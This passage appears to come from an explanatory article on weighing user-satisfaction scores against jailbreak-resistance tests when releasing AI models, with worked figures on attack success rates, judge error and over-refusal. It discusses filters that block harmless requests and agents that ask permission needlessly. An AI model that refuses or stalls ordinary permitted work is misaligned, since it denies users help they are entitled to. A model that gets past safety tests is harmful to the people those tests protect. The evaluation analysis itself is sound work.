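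Jain also described a trade-off. A model should stay within the scope of its task but not give up lazily when it meets difficulty. An agent that asks permission at every step would pass the safety tests but annoy its users. OpenAI's decision amounts to a threshold rule, under which better performance couldn't make up for a failure on alignment. In 2025 it had done the reverse, releasing a GPT-4o update that some testers had doubts about but users seemed to like.

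Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. One problem is that a company that sets its own threshold can also move it, and has a financial reason to when a strong model falls just short. An outside body could fix the threshold in advance, but it would still need the developer's access to the model and would face the same arbitrary choices about where to set it.

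Developers can restrict access to a model instead of releasing it to everyone or cancelling it. Kobie notes that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. In the expected-harm formula, this lowers the share of traffic from attackers but doesn't change the model's failure rate.

Capability also affects the formula. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's framework. That level is based on what a model can do, rather than how often it fails, but a jailbreak does more damage when the model is more capable of hacking. If the harm from each successful attack grows tenfold, the attack success rate has to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the expected harm the same. OpenAI responded with stronger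 monitoring and security, and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Where satisfaction should decide

Satisfaction ratings are a good way to choose among models that pass the safety thresholds. They reflect speed, clarity, tone and usefulness, which attack tests don't measure. They can also show when a safety measure is too restrictive.

Suppose the company adds a filter that stops 40 more attacks a month but also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. With about a million harmless conversations a month, it turns away 5,000 people, or 125 for every extra attack it stops. If 90% of those people would have given a thumbs up, as usual, but all of them now give a thumbs down, the score falls from 90% to 89.55%. An A/B test can detect this drop with about 71,000 ratings per group. Satisfaction scores are well suited to measuring over-refusal because it is fairly common and the people affected notice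 it at once.

The fall alone doesn't mean the company should remove the filter. If each successful attack costs $500, the filter saves $20,000 a month. It is worth keeping if each needless refusal costs the company 10 cents in lost goodwill, but not if it costs $10 because the customer leaves. Reviewers should also read a sample of the refusals that drew a thumbs down and sort them into harmless and harmful requests. The company can then loosen the filter for harmless requests and leave it unchanged for harmful ones, however many people complain.

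Complaints from real users are especially useful because fixed tests of over-refusal go out of date. A model may answer every question about killing a computer process and still refuse a question that no test writer thought of, such as a pharmacist's question about a drug interaction.

### What a combined report should state

A buyer can apply any of these rules only if the developer or tester publishes enough detail. The limits that MLCommons, an industry consortium, has published for its AILuminate safety benchmark are a good starting point. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the prompts are artificial, that the benchmark doesn't test sustained conversations, and that the results are uncertain because of the choice of prompts, errors by the model that judges the answers, and variation between answers to the same prompt. For an early version, MLCommons also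 stated that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness.

For model Y, a short report might look like this:

| What to state | Example for model Y |
|---|---|
| Samples | 40,000 ratings of ordinary customer requests in October; 1,000 harmful goals; the same model version and settings for both |
| Raters | Customers who chose to rate, covering 0.8% of conversations; no separate panel |
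| Attack effort | One try per goal with published jailbreaks and no follow-ups; ten tries on 100 of the goals broke 19 |
| Judge error | On 400 answers that people also checked, the judge caught 92% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of failed ones |
| Failures by severity | 45 minor, 4 serious, 1 critical |
| Uncertainty | 84% thumbs up, ±0.4 points; 95% resistance, with a lower bound of 93.7% |

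Each row can change the decision. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the attack success rate from 5% to about 4.4%, while allowing ten tries raises it to 19%, so the number of tries matters much more than the judge's errors. The ±0.4-point margin on satisfaction covers chance variation but doesn't account for the 99.2% of conversations that users didn't rate.

The severity row matters most for a company that fears one disastrous leak. One critical failure in 1,000 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. If the company can't accept a rate of 0.56%, it needs a larger test of that particular harm, however well the model resists attacks on average.
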